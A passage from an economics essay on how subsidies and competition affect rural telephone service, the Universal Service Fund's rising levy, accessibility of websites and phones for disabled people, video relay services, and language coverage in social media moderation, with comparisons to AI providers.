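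This is the cream-skimming described earlier, and even a less efficient rival can do it. A rival that spends $23 on a line could take every city customer from an established company that spends $20, because the established company has to charge $24.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, described the same weakness in *Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999). The court called overcharging one group to undercharge another an *implicit subsidy*, and noted that it works well only under regulation. An *explicit subsidy* is a grant that a carrier or customer receives openly.

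Suppose the government instead collects $4 a month on every city line, whoever sells it, and pays $36 a month towards each rural line. The old company can cut its city price to $20, so its customers still pay $24 including the levy. The rival that spends $23 on a line now has to charge $27 including the levy, so it can't undercut the old company. If another rival can supply a line for $17, its customers pay $21 and the rural lines are still subsidised.

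### What MCI did to the subsidy

In 1975 MCI began selling a long-distance service that let callers avoid AT&T's charges. A subscriber made a local call to MCI, which carried the conversation over its own lines to a city near the other person and completed it with another local call. MCI could undercut AT&T partly because it paid no share of its revenue to the local companies and so did not contribute to the subsidy.

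The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated calls between states, banned the service, lost in court and then allowed a modified version. State regulators, AT&T and the independent companies also opposed MCI, arguing that it was profiting from a price that regulators had deliberately set too high. The Justice Department thought AT&T's defence of its monopoly was illegal and sued. The case led to AT&T's breakup in 1984, which separated long-distance service from the local companies.

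The subsidies continued, although many analysts had expected them to end. The FCC proposed phasing them out, but small telephone companies, state regulators and influential members of Congress resisted. As a compromise, the FCC made long-distance companies pay a local company for every minute of a call that began or ended on its lines. In 1984 these *access charges* averaged about 17 cents of the 30 cents a minute that long-distance companies took in.

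Access charges were still an implicit subsidy that depended on the local companies' remaining monopoly. A long-distance call and a local call could use the same wires in the same way, but the long-distance company paid far more for the connection. By the early 1990s, new firms in Chicago and New York were running optical fibre directly to large customers, who could then bypass the local company.

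The FCC had expected this and was already cutting the subsidy to the large local companies. Brock and Corbett report that the price index for local service rose in every year from 1984 to 1993, while the index for interstate calls fell in eight of those ten years. Competition helped people who made many long-distance calls, and local subscribers paid more. The FCC protected two groups from the change by keeping or raising the payments to small rural companies and creating Lifeline, a discount for poor households.

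### Section 254 and the Universal Service Fund

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local service to competition as well, which would have ended the access charges. Section 254 of the Act therefore required the FCC to create "specific, predictable and sufficient" mechanisms for universal service. Rural customers were to have services and prices "reasonably comparable" to those in cities, and every carrier of interstate calls had to contribute "on an equitable and nondiscriminatory basis". This contribution works like the $4 levy in the example, except that Congress let the FCC set the amount. The section also forbids any long-distance company from charging rural customers more than city customers.

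The FCC set up the Universal Service Fund in 1997. Of the $7.2 billion it paid out in 2007, 62% went to companies with high costs, most of them rural. Schools and libraries received 25% in discounts on telephone and internet service, poor households received 12% and rural health clinics received 1%. (Relay calls for deaf people have a separate fund.)

Brock and Corbett estimated that in 2008 Delaware contributed $55 a year more per telephone line than it received, while Alaska received $620 a year more per line than it contributed. Without the subsidy, the average Alaskan bill would have been about $52 a month higher, if nobody changed their behaviour.

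The payments outlasted the monopoly, and in a form that anyone could inspect. It is harder to say whether they kept people connected. Brock and Corbett give three possibilities and don't choose between them:

- Rural customers would have given up their telephones without the subsidy. The fund then did a great deal of good.
- They would have moved to unsubsidised wireless service. The fund then did little good and delayed a better technology.
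- They would have kept the same service and paid more. The fund then moved money from cities to the country.

Poor households are more likely than rich ones to give up their telephones, so the discount for them probably did more to keep people connected than the payments to telephone companies did. In 2007 the discount reached 6.6 million subscribers outside tribal lands and saved them an average of $8.96 a month. The high-cost payments to companies did not depend on customers' income. Brock and Corbett point out that a company serving a wealthy mountain resort would receive as much as one with similar costs serving poor families.

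Paying companies according to their costs also gave them less reason to cut those costs. About half of one large category of high-cost support went to the 1% of lines that cost the most. Wireless competitors received the same amount per line as the company they competed with, so in some places the fund helped pay for two networks where customers could hardly support one.

Critics still want the $4.5 billion high-cost programme closed. Hearn (2026), in *SpaceX Has Company*, reported that Consumers' Research, a non-profit group that has repeatedly sued over the fund, wants the FCC to end the programme. SpaceX sells satellite internet service in rural areas, so it would gain customers if its rivals lost their subsidies. But satellite service also makes the second of the three possibilities more plausible than it was in 2012, and the critics have a reasonable case for paying less to companies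 whose customers could now buy it instead.

Billy Jack Gregg, a retired consumer advocate who once sat on the board of the Universal Service Fund's administrator, says policymakers have done an "admirable job" of controlling demand for the fund's money (Broadband Breakfast, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%*, 2026). He says demand has risen only from about $6 billion in 2010 to between $8 billion and $9 billion. That answers the charge that the fund is out of control, but not the question of whether its high-cost payments are worth making.

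### Why the levy is nearing half of the bill

Carriers paid 5.7% of their interstate revenue into the Universal Service Fund (USF) in 2000 and 14% in 2010. The rate is set to reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). Most carriers add the cost to their customers' bills.

The rate is roughly the fund's expenses divided by the revenue the FCC can levy, which Gregg puts at about $75 billion in 2003 and $32.3 billion in 2025. People now make calls and send messages over broadband, which doesn't contribute because the law has treated it as a different kind of service. Unlimited calling plans have also removed most separate charges for long distance. The 1999 court decision also barred the FCC from levying revenue from calls within a state.

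The rate rises faster than revenue falls because carriers' revenue includes the charge that customers pay towards the fund. The FCC subtracts that charge before dividing the fund's expenses by carriers' revenue, so with expenses E and revenue R, the rate is close to E/(R − E). The table shows this for a fund that needs $8.5 billion a year, leaving out smaller adjustments.

| Revenue that the FCC can levy | Fund as a share of that revenue | Approximate published rate |
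|---|---|---|
| $75 billion (the 2003 figure) | 11% | 13% |
| $50 billion | 17% | 20% |
| $32.3 billion (the 2025 figure) | 26% | 36% |
| $25 billion | 34% | 52% |

Recent figures fit this. The revenue base was $7.22 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at $6.91 billion for the fourth. The rate rose from 38.8% in the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) to 42% in Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (2026). Those rates imply that the fund needed about $2 billion in each quarter, so the shrinking base accounts for most of the increase in the rate.

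In the example with 90 city lines, suppose 30 city customers switch to internet calls that carry no levy. The other 60 must pay $6 each to raise the same $360, and the higher charge gives them a reason to leave too. Internet calling undermines the levy as MCI undermined AT&T's prices, by drawing away the customers who fund the subsidy. A levy protects a subsidy from competition only if it covers the services that customers can switch to.

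The FCC has widened the base before. It first counted 15% of a wireless bill as interstate revenue, then 28.5%, and has counted 37.1% since 2006. Gregg wants broadband providers to contribute, and Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, also considers the funding model outdated and a matter for Congress. A levy on broadband would spread the cost over a much larger base but raise the price of the service the fund is meant to promote.

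### The fund in court

Consumers' Research first challenged the levy as unconstitutional, arguing that Congress had handed its power to the FCC, which had in turn handed its own to a private company. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments 6–3 on 27 June 2025 (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

The private company is the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a non-profit corporation that the FCC created in 1997 to collect the money and pay it out. Its legal status gave the challengers a second argument, which won on 15 October 2026 in the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). Three judges held that a federal agency can't create a corporation to act for it without specific authorisation from Congress, and that Congress never gave the FCC that authorisation for USAC.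 They cancelled the 38.1% rate for the last quarter of 2025 because the FCC had relied on USAC's projections to set it.

The ruling directly affects a single quarter, but Lide and Stokes's *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (2026) notes that Consumers' Research has challenged every quarterly rate since the Supreme Court's decision. Carriers must still pay in the meantime. On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 judges of the court to rehear the case, and consumer groups and a rural broadband association did the same. Neenan's *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC warned the decision could disrupt the fund as soon as it takes effect, which was due the following week.

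Congress could fix the legal defect by authorising USAC to run the fund, since the October ruling concerned who runs it and did not change the carriers' duty to contribute. The shrinking revenue base is harder to fix because that means choosing somebody new to charge.

### What carries over to AI

AI providers already have a broad cross-subsidy. Most ChatGPT users have no subscription, so subscribers, business customers and investors cover much of the cost of serving them. But a blind student with a free account receives this subsidy only because she doesn't pay, which doesn't mean anybody is paying for better image descriptions.

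AI companies don't generally publish what a language or accessibility feature costs or earns them, so outsiders can't tell which of these lose money. The telephone subsidy was just as hard to see while it was part of access charges. Some AI companies probably do serve small groups at a loss, out of conviction, for their reputation or in the hope of future customers, but they can stop whenever margins tighten.

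AT&T's monopoly made it possible to overcharge city callers, but regulators made sure the money reached rural lines. An unregulated monopolist could have kept it, so AT&T's history doesn't show that a dominant AI company would look after small groups.

Cream-skimming could happen in AI too, because profitable business customers are easy to identify and open-weight models are cheap enough to tempt them away. A company that loses them has less to spend on supporting Welsh. But a rural telephone line cost $60 every month, while adapting a model to a language is mostly a fixed cost. Open-weight models also reduce that cost, whereas MCI did not make copper wire cheaper. Competition in AI can therefore shrink both the subsidy and the need for it, and nobody has measured which shrinks faster.

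The political case for a fund would be weaker than it was for telephones. City subscribers gained something from the rural subsidy because they could call people in rural areas, but English speakers gain very little when a chatbot supports Māori. Rural areas also had members of Congress and local telephone companies to fight for the money, whereas blind people are spread across the country and rarely decide an election.

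The sums might be small, though. A fund paying for 100 language or accessibility projects, at the $2 million a year each used in earlier examples, would need $200 million a year. If ChatGPT's 35 million paying consumers in mid-2025 each paid $20 a month, they brought in $8.4 billion a year, and a levy of about 2.4% on that revenue alone would have covered the fund.

Deciding what the levy should cover would be harder. A charge on chatbot subscriptions would miss free assistants funded by advertising and open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. Google and Microsoft also sell AI as part of office software, so a regulator would have to guess how much of each bill was for AI, much as the FCC guesses how much of a wireless bill is interstate. A narrow levy would push customers towards whatever it left out. General taxation would avoid this, but a legislature could cut the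 funding in any year's budget.

A fund would also have to decide whom to pay. The telephone fund subsidised two companies on the same rural road, and an AI fund would repeat that mistake if it paid every provider to learn the same language. It could instead pay once for recordings, translations and tests that any provider may use. Each provider would then need fewer speakers to cover its remaining costs, and several might compete to serve a language that none would otherwise have supported.

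Such a fund would help with features that people want but providers find too expensive. Rural households wanted telephones and bought them once the price was low enough. Money alone would do much less for a safeguard that a company leaves out because users find it irritating.

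## Has competition or law made technology usable for disabled people?

Blind and deaf people want websites, phones and calls they can use, much as rural households wanted telephones, so competition has a fair chance of providing these. But the number of competitors varies widely among these markets. Millions of websites compete for visitors, while two companies supply the software on nearly every smartphone. In the United States, two firms carry almost all telephone calls made in sign language, and a fund much like the one for rural lines pays them.

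### A million home pages

A blind person's screen reader can describe a picture on a web page only if the page's code includes a description, and it can name a button only if the button has a label. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard, set out these requirements and others, such as enough contrast for people with low vision.

Every year WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, tests the home pages of the million most popular websites. Its program, WAVE, opens each page as a browser would, lets the scripts finish and counts the faults that very probably break the guidelines. WebAIM (2026) reported an average of 56.1 errors a page, up from 51 the year before. The earlier error counts in the table come from WebAIM (2023) and WebAIM (2025), and the failure rates come from *This, Still Not for Everyone* by the web designer Matthias Ott (2026).

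| Year | Errors per home page | Home pages with a detected failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50.8 | 96.8% |
| 2023 | 50.0 | 96.3% |
| 2024 | 56.8 | 95.9% |
| 2025 | 51.0 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | 56.1 | 95.9% |

Ott suspects that a statistician would call this year's higher failure rate normal variation, and the error count was slightly higher in 2024. The average home page also grew from 1,257 elements (headings, pictures, buttons and so on) in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, according to the accessibility consultants Lancaster and Cutmore (2026), in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. The share of elements with an error fell slightly, from 4.1% to 3.9%, but a blind visitor still has about five more errors to get past on the average page than in 2025.

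WebAIM's count misses many accessibility errors, since popular automated tools each find fewer than half of them (HTTP Archive, 2025). These tools can detect that a picture has no description, but they can't reliably detect a wrong one. WebAIM also tests only home pages, not the checkout, and counts a faint footnote the same as an unlabelled payment button. Its figure is useful for tracking accessibility over time, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people give up on a site.

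The faults it does find are basic. Six types, including faint text, undescribed pictures and unlabelled form fields, make up 96% of the total, and the same six have been the most common for years. A designer can fix faint text by choosing a darker grey, so cost explains little of the problem. A more likely reason is that the owner never learns of the lost customer. Respondents to Lancaster and Cutmore's survey mostly met visual barriers while browsing, long before paying, and a shop can't easily tell a visitor who left because of them from one who disliked its prices. Leaving also doesn't help the visitor much if 96% of the alternatives fail as well.

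Online shops face as much competition as any sites, yet their pages are among the least accessible. They averaged 71.2 accessibility errors in 2025 and 71 this year (Retail Focus, 2026). Sites with American government addresses averaged 19.6 in 2025. Most of those are in English, and English pages averaged 39.8, so the government sites had about half the errors of comparable pages. Federal agencies have been legally required to make their sites accessible since 2001, which probably accounts for some of the gap. But government sites also carry few advertisements, and WebAIM found more errors on pages with almost any of the large advertising networks. Private companies can do reasonably well too. Personal finance sites averaged 37.7, about the same as government sites worldwide.

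Most website owners don't write their own code, and their choice of tool seems to affect accessibility. Pages built with Webflow averaged 28.4 errors, those on WordPress 50.0, and those on Shopify, a platform for online shops, 69.6. WebAIM warns that these differences may reflect the kinds of site built with each tool. WordPress ran 241,401 of the million home pages, so its developers could improve more pages with one good template than thousands of separate owners will fix themselves. Making a template accessible costs the same however many sites use it, so a large supplier can spread the cost further.

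### Who put a screen reader in the iPhone?

When Apple released the iPhone in 2007, blind people couldn't use it. The front was a sheet of glass with one button, and the phone couldn't read the screen aloud. Blind people could buy a Nokia or Samsung phone and add a screen reader for $250, which brought the total to about the price of an iPhone, according to Texas Standard.

In June 2009 Apple built a screen reader called VoiceOver into the iPhone 3GS. Users touch the screen to hear the name of the item under their finger, then tap twice to open it. Apple spent 36 seconds on VoiceOver and three other accessibility features at the end of a two-hour presentation, according to MacStories' *A Timeline of iOS Accessibility*.

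Apple was under legal pressure by then. Blindness organisations had asked for an accessible iPhone, and the company faced threats of lawsuits. Massachusetts had approached Apple because blind students couldn't use the lectures that colleges published through iTunes, its music program. The state's attorney general, Martha Coakley, had told the company that iTunes broke federal and state disability law (Adweek's *Apple to Redesign iTunes for the Blind*). In September 2008 Apple agreed to make iTunes accessible (National Federation of the Blind, 2008). Federal agencies also have to buy technology that their disabled staff can use, so an inaccessible phone was harder to sell to the government.

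The agreement covered iTunes and not the phone, but people needed iTunes to set up an iPhone, so it removed one obstacle. It can't fully explain why Apple made the iPhone accessible to blind people. Apple had put VoiceOver into the Mac in 2005, before any of this, and nine months is a short time to redesign a touch screen for people who can't see it. Apple says little about its plans, and nobody outside the company can tell how much was due to the law and how much to its own engineers.

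Coakley started with Apple because she expected its competitors to have to follow. "Apple is the leader, they've become the industry standard," she said in AppleInsider's *Apple makes iTunes 8, iTunes U content accessible to the blind*. A state lawyer can negotiate with one dominant company but not with a million website owners, which is an advantage of concentration that the radio models leave out.

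Competition followed when Google added its own screen reader, TalkBack, to Android later in 2009. In WebAIM's surveys of screen-reader users, which began that year, the share whose main mobile device was made by Apple rose from 30% in 2010 to about 74% around 2015. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), it was 73.3%, against 24.0% for Android. Respondents are volunteers, and more than half live in North America, but sampling is unlikely to explain a shift that large. Blind customers moved to the phone that worked for them, so companies that wanted their business could see what they had to offer.

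Having only two systems also leaves disabled users with few alternatives. In 2013 Apple redesigned the iPhone's software with thin lettering and transparent panels, which people with low vision found much harder to read. After complaints, it added settings for bolder text and stronger contrast. A user who disliked the new design could have moved to Android, but only by replacing the phone and learning a different screen reader. In Africa and the Middle East, where just 34% of respondents use Apple devices, people probably choose a phone by price before they consider accessibility.

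### The free rival on Windows

Apple doesn't let other companies' programs read the whole iPhone screen, so nobody else could have added a screen reader to the 2007 model. Microsoft allows this on Windows, where specialists have competed for decades. In the 2026 survey, 55.0% of respondents mainly used JAWS, a commercial program, and 32.9% mainly used NVDA, which is free. Only 0.4% relied mainly on Narrator, the screen reader included with Windows, though 36.1% used it at times.

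Michael Curran, a blind programmer, started writing the screen reader NVDA in April 2006 and invited another blind programmer, James Teh, to join him. Their non-profit organisation, NV Access, relies on grants and donations, and volunteers have translated the program into more than 55 languages. NV Access notes that commercial screen readers often cost more than the computer.

NVDA, which is free, reached people who could not afford JAWS. It is the main screen reader for 83% of respondents in Africa and the Middle East, 77.4% in Asia and 15.6% in North America, where employers and public agencies often pay for JAWS. About a quarter of NVDA users gave cost as their main reason for choosing it, compared with 1.4% of JAWS users. JAWS users mostly cited comfort and experience with the program, which one would expect to make switching harder.

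Two blind people built the screen reader NVDA, much as the Māori broadcaster built its own speech models. They could do so because Windows was open enough. Neither rivalry between large companies nor a legal duty produced NVDA, and blind people are the whole market for its developer, NV Access. Specialist products can also disappear. According to WebAIM, Window-Eyes, another Windows screen reader, was free with Microsoft Office for a time but has since been withdrawn.

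### A market that the law created

A deaf person who signs can telephone a hearing person through the *video relay service*. She signs over video to an interpreter, who calls the other person, speaks her words and signs back the reply. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires telephone companies to provide relay services "functionally equivalent" to ordinary calls. Callers pay nothing extra. The FCC pays the providers by the minute from a fund that collects about 2.3% of carriers' revenue, including revenue from calls within a state. The fund needs $1.56 billion for all its relay services in the year to June 2027.

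Since the regulator sets the price, providers can compete only on quality. The current rates come from the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026):

| Provider's monthly minutes | Pay per minute, July 2026 to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1 million or fewer | $8.61 |
| More than 1 million: the first million | $6.96 |
| More than 1 million: the rest | $4.35 |

A provider that handles 4.3 million minutes a month earns an average of $4.96 a minute, so a small provider gets almost 75% more per minute for the same work.

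A small provider's costs per call are higher because it needs more spare interpreters relative to its calls. FCC rules require providers to answer 80% of each month's calls within two minutes, so some interpreters must sit waiting. If calls arrive at random and last four minutes on average, then by the standard formula for call centres, a provider with an average of five calls in progress needs seven interpreters on duty, 40% more than it has calls. A provider with an average of 100 calls in progress needs 103, or 3% more. The small provider in this example would handle about 216,000 minutes of calls a month if it averaged five calls at once, day and night.

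The FCC set the current rates in *Video Relay Service Compensation Formula* (2023). It said that a single rate for all providers would probably drive out the last small one and leave callers with two companies. It wanted a third because competitors push each other to exceed the minimum standards and because a small company may serve people the large ones overlook.

Providers disagree about how far the cost per minute keeps falling as volume grows. Sorenson, the largest provider, argued that it stops falling at about 250,000 minutes a month. Its main rival, ZP Better Together, argued that it keeps falling up to at least 5 million. Each figure favors the company that offered it, because a lower rate for later minutes hurts the largest provider most. The FCC found neither argument persuasive and kept the lower rate for minutes beyond the first million.

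Sorenson also gives customers its own video equipment, which connects directly only to its own service. The fund pays for software that runs on ordinary phones and computers, but not for devices or programs tied to one provider. Sorenson said its devices offer sharper pictures and more screen space. The FCC replied that callers don't need them to make a call and paying for them would make people depend on one company. Providers may still give them away at their own expense, as Sorenson does.

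Some deafblind people, a smaller group within this one, did worse under competition. They can sign to an interpreter but can't see the reply, so the interpreter types it and they read it on a braille display. GlobalVRS, a small firm, was the only provider of this service until it announced in 2023 that it was leaving the business. Most of the service's costs are fixed, and GlobalVRS had asked for extra pay reserved for small specialists. The FCC refused because a larger company might do the job better and more cheaply. Sorenson took on the service, and the FCC allowed for the fixed costs in the general rate and added a supplement, now 22 cents a minute.

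### Why two firms still hold nearly all of it

Sorenson had 75% to 80% of the market in 2010, according to *Lost in Interpretation* (2024), a report by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns on private equity's effects. ZP has since taken some of that share, helped by a merger of two competitors. After GlobalVRS left, the only other established provider was Convo, a small deaf-owned company. A 2024 FCC list of certified providers also includes a newcomer, Tive.

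Higher payments have kept a small provider, Convo, in business, but the FCC noted in 2023 that the company's traffic had hardly increased since 2017. A new company can't attract callers with a lower price, because they already pay nothing. It also has to staff the service all night for a handful of calls, despite a national shortage of sign-language interpreters, and persuade people to give up equipment they already have.

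Complaints about quality have intensified. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project reports that users have told the FCC about dropped calls, tired interpreters and interpreters who don't know medical vocabulary. At a protest in February 2025, interpreters from both large companies described low pay and poor service (Texas Public Radio, 2025). Two weeks later, members of Congress (2025) wrote to the FCC about deteriorating quality. In *ASL Interpreters Are Unionizing* (2026), an interpreter says ZP fired her two days after a manager rebuked her for talking about the union.

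The union is trying to organise these workers, and the campaign group supports it, so neither is neutral. Sorenson answered the protest with a signed video message, while ZP did not immediately respond (The Daily Moth's *ASL Interpreters Union holds press conference in front of FCC building*). Sorenson says that its training academy helps interpreters deliver "the highest quality interpreting services". The companies' best defence would be figures on their own service, but the FCC lets them keep the yearly complaint summaries they file and most performance figures confidential, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project. Callers are supposed to reward the better provider, but they can only find out which one it is by trying both.

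The FCC raised the rates in 2023 to pay for better service. It assumed that each provider's spending on interpreters would be 65% higher than in 2020–21, and it reserved the right to cut the rates if wages didn't follow. The campaign group found that interpreters had received only modest cost-of-living rises by 2024, but the FCC has kept raising the rates with inflation. CWA, a communications workers' union, had earlier complained that deaf people "cannot simply 'vote with their feet'" if the dominant providers cut staff. Deaf people can switch between the two large companies to some extent, but this doesn't help if both are short of staff.

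In 2011 the FCC asked whether companies should instead bid for contracts to provide the service. Bidding would bring back price competition and end the spending on winning each other's customers. That spending is smaller than critics suggest, about 13 cents a minute or 3.1% of costs by the FCC's figures. But deaf callers would have no alternative provider between auctions.

### Automatic captions and AI descriptions

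The same fund pays for telephone captions for people who can speak but can't hear the reply well. A human assistant used to produce the captions, with or without software. The fund now also pays for captions produced by speech recognition alone, at a lower rate. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025) shows that the rate for automatic captions dropped from $1.17 a minute to $1.05, and it is now $0.95. Over the same period, the rate for captions with a human assistant rose from $1.35 to $1.45. Providers get another 23 cents if they pay the assistant at least $18.38 an hour.

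A provider that meets that wage therefore earns 73 cents more for each minute a person captions. The wage is 31 cents a minute, so the extra money covers it only if the assistant spends at least 42% of paid time captioning, not counting benefits, training or supervision. The rates don't force companies to automate, but they give a small provider whose assistants are often idle little reason to keep using people.

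The saving makes sense if the software is as accurate, but the person reading the captions can't easily judge that. Someone who can't hear the call won't know that the software turned "fifteen" milligrams into "fifty". Providers can compete over delays and missing words, which users notice, but they lose very few customers over plausible mistakes.

AI companies built models that understand pictures because sighted customers also wanted to ask about photographs and charts, so blind people got picture descriptions almost as a by-product. Blind users gained because the majority wanted much the same thing, which is an example of a preference externality. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60.1% of screen-reader users said they commonly use AI to describe images, and 40.6% said they use it for guidance through online tasks. Only 8.2% selected none of the listed uses.

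In 2025 the average home page had about 11 pictures with no description. A blind person can now have an AI assistant describe them without waiting for website owners to act. But 44% of those pictures were links, and describing a red shoe doesn't always tell the visitor where the link leads. Among users surveyed, 83.9% still said better websites would help them more than better assistive technology, down slightly from 85.9% in 2024.

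### Code written by AI

AI tools now write a good deal of the web's code, and accessibility specialists suspect that they are making websites less accessible. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* attributes this year's increase in errors partly to "vibe coding", in which someone describes a site to an AI tool and publishes the result with little checking. Lancaster and Cutmore also think AI is probably contributing, because it spreads whatever habits are already common.

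ARIA attributes are labels that developers add to web pages to tell a screen reader what an element is, and badly written ones mislead it. The average page had about 106 of them in 2025 and more than 133 in 2026. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it, and 35% of the menus built with ARIA created barriers. An AI tool trained on such pages could easily copy the mistakes.

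However, ARIA pages are also more complicated, and WebAIM's test records which frameworks a page uses but not whether a person or a model wrote it. The average was higher in 2024, when AI tools wrote far less code, than it is this year. Settling the question would require having people and current models build the same page, then testing the results with disabled users.

AI providers have more incentive to make coding tools fast than to make them label buttons, because developers choose the tools, and most developers can see the page and will notice a slow tool sooner than an unlabelled button. Blind visitors, who rely on those labels, have no say in the choice. But a few companies supply the leading models, and if one trained its model to label every button by default, it would improve pages for thousands of site owners who have never heard of the accessibility guidelines. A large customer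 with legal accessibility duties, such as a bank or a government, could ask for that.

### What the law now requires

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers goods and services including computers, smartphones, banking, e-books and online shops, and national authorities enforce it. Very small service companies are exempt, and other companies can claim that complying would be a disproportionate burden. Some services under older contracts have until 2030 to comply. WebAIM's 2026 test ran eight months after the Act began to apply and covered sites worldwide, so the rise in errors is very weak evidence of whether the Act works. An AI company that sells subscriptions to European consumers online has to make the sale accessible, but the Act doesn't list chatbots as a separate product.

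In the United States, the Justice Department adopted a rule in April 2024 that requires state and local governments to meet version 2.1 of the guidelines on their websites and apps. The rule gave places with at least 50,000 people until 24 April 2026 and smaller ones until 26 April 2027. WebAIM's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) warned of "credible rumors" that the department might postpone or withdraw the rule, so these deadlines may have changed. Private companies face lawsuits under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but the department has never set a technical standard for their websites.

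Article 16 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams, to meet the accessibility requirements in the Accessibility Act and the EU's rules for public websites. This clause was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. Under the clause, a recruitment tool must work with a blind applicant's screen reader, but chatbots that describe photographs for blind people usually aren't covered.

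## Do rival social media platforms protect small communities?

Greek speakers on a social network can't easily find out whether anyone at the company reads Greek, whereas a blind customer soon finds out whether an app works with her screen reader. They see the abuse that stays up but not the posts that moderators took down, and no company lists its moderators when people sign up.

*Content moderation* means checking what users post against the platform's rules and the law. It is partly a feature and partly a safeguard. Nearly everybody wants the platform to remove scams, but far fewer people will switch platforms over abuse aimed at a group they don't belong to.

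### What another language costs

Platforms usually moderate in two steps. Software scores posts by how likely they are to break a rule, and human reviewers read some of the high-scoring ones. For each language, platforms need separate examples to train the software and reviewers who know the slang and local politics. National laws differ too, as HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) points out.

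Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which costs about $175,000 at $20 an hour. According to Liu, Yildirim and Zhang's *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Facebook said in 2019 that it would spend 5% of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, on moderation. A platform that earned $10 a year from each user and spent the same share would need about 350,000 users of a language to pay for that one reviewer. If all three million speakers of a language used the same platform, it could afford eight reviewers, but if they were split evenly among ten platforms, each would have only 300,000 users, too few to pay for one.

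A platform that can afford moderators may not hire enough of them. Facebook had few serious rivals in Myanmar, and NYU Stern reported in 2020 that the company had expanded there and into Ethiopia without enough moderators who understood the local languages.

Scarce data also makes moderation software worse. CDT (2025), an American digital-rights group, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, all of which it classes as low-resource languages. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) partly blames the companies for keeping users' posts to themselves and investing little in markets that earn them little. If that is right, outsiders can't easily build the missing tools, even if many want to.

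The cost also grows with the number of posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from 21 September 2022, about five weeks before Elon Musk bought Twitter. On average, 0.29% were hateful. When the researchers scored the tweets with detection software, the highest-scoring 3.2% included about half of the hateful ones. In a language with 100,000 tweets a day, reviewers would have to read 3,200 to find about 145 hateful ones.

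Tonneau and colleagues used these figures to estimate what it would cost to prevent 80% of people's exposure to hate. Moderating German would cost about $21 million a year. English would take 1.3% of Twitter's revenue, and all eight languages together 7.9%. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because the software was worse at Arabic. With the staff that the company reported in 2023, English, French and German would have had meaningful protection, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese almost none. Those last three languages have hundreds of millions of speakers but bring in little revenue.

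Better models could change this, because one model that handles many languages spreads its cost over all of them. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, caught most of the hateful posts only by also flagging large numbers of harmless ones, but it is a year old and stronger models have since been released.

### Sixteen million people without a moderator

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compiles six platforms' reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives the results as shares of each platform's users.

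| Platform | EU users with no moderator for their national language | Share of the platform's EU users |
|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 16 million | 14% |
| LinkedIn | 8 million | 16% |
| Snapchat | 7 million | 7% |
| YouTube, Meta, TikTok | few, since they covered nearly every official language | not given |

These counts are based on country and national language, so they include people who post in English. In these countries, an average of 31% of tweets were in the languages for which X had no moderators, so the number of people who write in those languages is probably well below 16 million. However, X sought users in some of them, offering its menus in Greek, Czech and Romanian without a moderator for any of the three.

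Having one moderator doesn't mean much if there are millions of posts. Tonneau and colleagues therefore divided the number of moderators in each language by the amount of content, and compared the result with English. The platforms don't publish the amount of content, so *Language Disparities* had to estimate it:

1. For X, the researchers used all 375 million tweets from that same day in September 2022. For YouTube, they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos.
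2. A program guessed the language of each item. Such programs make mistakes, particularly with short texts.
3. Native speakers checked a sample of the guesses. The researchers then corrected the program's confidence scores, so that a score of 70% meant it was right about 70% of the time.
4. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random redraws of the data to see how much the answer varied.

X had 27 moderators for every million English posts a day. The rate was about two per million for Spanish and Arabic, or 7% of the English rate, and 9% of the English rate for Portuguese. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian had 78 times as many posts. On YouTube, the rate was higher for most EU languages than for English, though not for Spanish or Portuguese. The average rate for the three languages spoken mostly in the Global South was 55% of the English rate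 on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

The tweets are a year or two older than the staffing figures, and a head count doesn't account for hours worked or software. Correcting for these problems could change a ratio substantially, but it is unlikely to raise 7% to parity.

The table doesn't show how competition affects language coverage. All six platforms compete for users in the same 27 countries, so the number of rivals can't explain why YouTube covered nearly every language and X didn't. Size explains it better, because a platform with more users can spread the cost of a Bulgarian moderator across more of them. Measuring the effect of competition would require comparing places or periods with different numbers of platforms, which this study doesn't do. If size is the reason, breaking a large platform into several small ones would probably leave more languages uncovered.

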